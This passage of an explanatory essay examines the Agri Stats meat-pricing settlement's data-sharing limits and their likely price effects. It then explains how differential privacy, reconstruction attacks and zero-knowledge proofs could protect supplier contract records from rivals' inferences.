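In reports that cover at least half of US sales of the relevant meat, each total or average would need data from at least three processors, with no single processor accounting for more than 70%. The data would have to be at least 45 days old on average. Agri Stats would have to wait at least 90 days after a production decision, such as how many breeding chicks to raise, before reporting it.

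The contributor rule has the form that sdcTools describes as inadequate. Three processors with 50%, 49% and 1% of a total would pass, and the second could estimate the first's figure to within 2%. The ban on participant lists makes this harder, but a large processor probably knows who its main rivals are.

Quartile averages could reveal even more, because each needs at least three plants but not three companies. If one company owns the three most expensive plants in a report on twelve, the top quartile's average is that company's average. sdcTools advises combining a company's branches into a single contributor before applying any rule. In reports covering less than half of US sales, the minimum of three doesn't apply, so two processors would be enough.

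The 45-day rule mainly affects the weekly reports, whose data used to be 6 to 13 days old. The monthly reports already used data 30 to 60 days old. Under the new rule, February's figures could appear on 1 April, when they would be 32 to 59 days old, so the monthly timetable would hardly change.

Under the 90-day rule, processors could still learn of an expansion about three months before the new breeding chicks lay their first eggs. But they would see only an industry total or average, not a jump at one rival's plant.

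The sales reports are the most important loss for processors. The government's economist, Marc Rysman, estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped participating in Agri Stats, after accounting for other influences. Bacon prices rose by over 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. These are one side's estimates, and because of the settlement, no court will test them at trial in this case. They are still the best evidence here that cutting off records can change prices.

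The Justice Department says the court may enter the judgment after a 60-day comment period if it finds the judgment is in the public interest. On 18 May the court ordered Agri Stats to follow the terms in the meantime. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the court had entered the final judgment.

Critics wanted the government to go much further. In American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), the campaign group's lawyer Lee Hepner complained that it was asking Agri Stats to be "a bit more discreet" instead of shutting the company down. The group objected that consultants could keep advising competing processors and that processors could still post sensitive figures on their own websites. An antitrust lawyer quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* (2026) predicted "even higher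 prices for chicken, turkey, and pork".

The terms filed on 15 May forbid Agri Stats from continuing its sales reports, contrary to another claim by the American Economic Liberties Project. The complaint is partly right, because the company may still publish average profits calculated from sales data. A processor that knows the average profit and average cost per pound can add them to estimate the average price.

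According to NTD's *Justice Department Settles Agri Stats Meat Pricing Case*, Agri Stats president Eric Scholer said the company's reports had helped chicken producers expand production and cut costs. Under the judgment, a plant manager who could once study the best plant's figures would see only the average for the best quarter of plants. Meat buyers, to whom Agri Stats had refused to sell its reports, would be able to buy most of them. So would anyone else in the country, for no more than a processor with one plant pays on average.

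### Added noise

A publisher can also make some entries wrong on purpose. Suppose it announces that it reverses each completion flag with a probability of 10%. If a rival initially thinks the supplier was equally likely to have kept or broken a contract, seeing a "yes" can make the rival only 90% sure that the supplier delivered.

This is a simple form of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It guarantees that changing any one record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor, written *e*^ε. A kept contract appears as "yes" 90% of the time and a broken one does 10% of the time, so the factor is 9 and ε is about 2.2. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection.

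The guarantee covers one record, but all of a supplier's contracts may depend on the same threshold. Suppose the supplier breaches only for better offers, and a rival starts with even odds that the threshold is above or below 112. Each "yes" at a spot price of 112 multiplies the odds that the threshold is at least 112 by 9, so three of them raise the odds to 729 to 1.

Hiding the threshold would take far more than 10% noise, and even 10% would make it hard for buyers to compare suppliers. A perfect supplier would appear to break 10% of its contracts, and one that breaks 10% would appear to break 18%. Over 20 contracts, they would average 2 and 3.6 apparent breaches, so chance can easily make the perfect supplier look worse.

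Publishers more often add noise to totals. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution a supplier could make. If that is 60 units and ε is 1, the standard method adds an error that averages 60 units, which is two-thirds of a total of 90 but less than 1% of a total of 10,000. Noise therefore distorts large totals the least, and these are also the totals from which rivals can learn the least by subtraction.

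Protection weakens as the publisher releases more totals. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database of yes-or-no entries. A reader can choose any group of entries, and the database's owner gives a slightly wrong count of the "yes" entries in that group. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are too small, the reader can reconstruct almost the whole database.

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 completion flags and every count it gives is within 5 of the truth. A reader looks for any list of 1,000 flags that fits all the published counts to within 5. Some contracts may be "yes" in the registry but "no" in the reader's list. The true count of "yes" flags in this group is the size of the group, while the count in the reader's list is zero. Both counts are within 5 of the same published number, so the group has at most 10 contracts. The same argument limits the opposite mistakes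 to 10, so the reader's list has at most 20 wrong flags out of 1,000.

That proof needs a count for every possible group, which no registry could publish. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that counts for a manageable number of random groups are enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of entries, a square root of about 32 here. A registry that publishes counts by month, region, product and buyer releases counts for many overlapping groups, although the groups are not random.

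Differential privacy lets the publisher track this loss, because the ε values of separate releases add up. A weekly release with an ε of 0.1 can change a rival's odds by only about 11%, but after a year the total is 5.2, and the odds could have changed by a factor of about 180. The publisher has to choose a limit in advance and stop publishing when the total reaches it, which is awkward because buyers expect the record to be up to date.

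### Proofs that hide the terms

A supplier may be able to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it met a contract's terms without revealing those terms to anyone. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls behind their back, may swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours will always answer correctly, while someone bluffing has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 answers right. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red.

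The supplier and buyer would first publish a coded fingerprint of the contract, which fixes the terms without revealing them. After delivery, the buyer signs a receipt. The supplier then uses both to compute a proof that the receipt shows at least the contracted quantity and a date no later than the deadline. Anyone can check the proof without learning the price, quantity or deadline.

The proof can't show that the receipt is genuine. A supplier could sign contracts with its own shell companies and prove that it kept every one, much as some x402 sellers appear to pay themselves. Buyers also lose details that would help them judge a failure, such as whether the supplier was one unit short or delivered nothing.

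A rival can still infer a limit from a proof that reveals only that the supplier kept its contract. If the supplier posts the proof on the day it delivers, when the public spot price is 112, the rival can use the delivery rule to get a lower limit of 92, the same as from an ordinary completion flag. If no proof has appeared by the deadline, the rival can treat the contract as breached.

The supplier can reveal less by proving something less specific, for example that it kept at least 18 of its last 20 contracts. This removes the upper limit on the price, because the rival can't tell whether there was a breach. But if the rival knows that at least three of the 20 fell due when the spot price was 112 or more, the supplier must have kept at least one of those, so the lower limit of 92 still holds.

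Goodwill protects against rivals' inferences better than cryptography does. The more closely buyers watch the record, the more a supplier loses by breaching. If a breach could cost the supplier up to 30 per unit in future business, the lower limit rivals can infer falls from 92 to 62.
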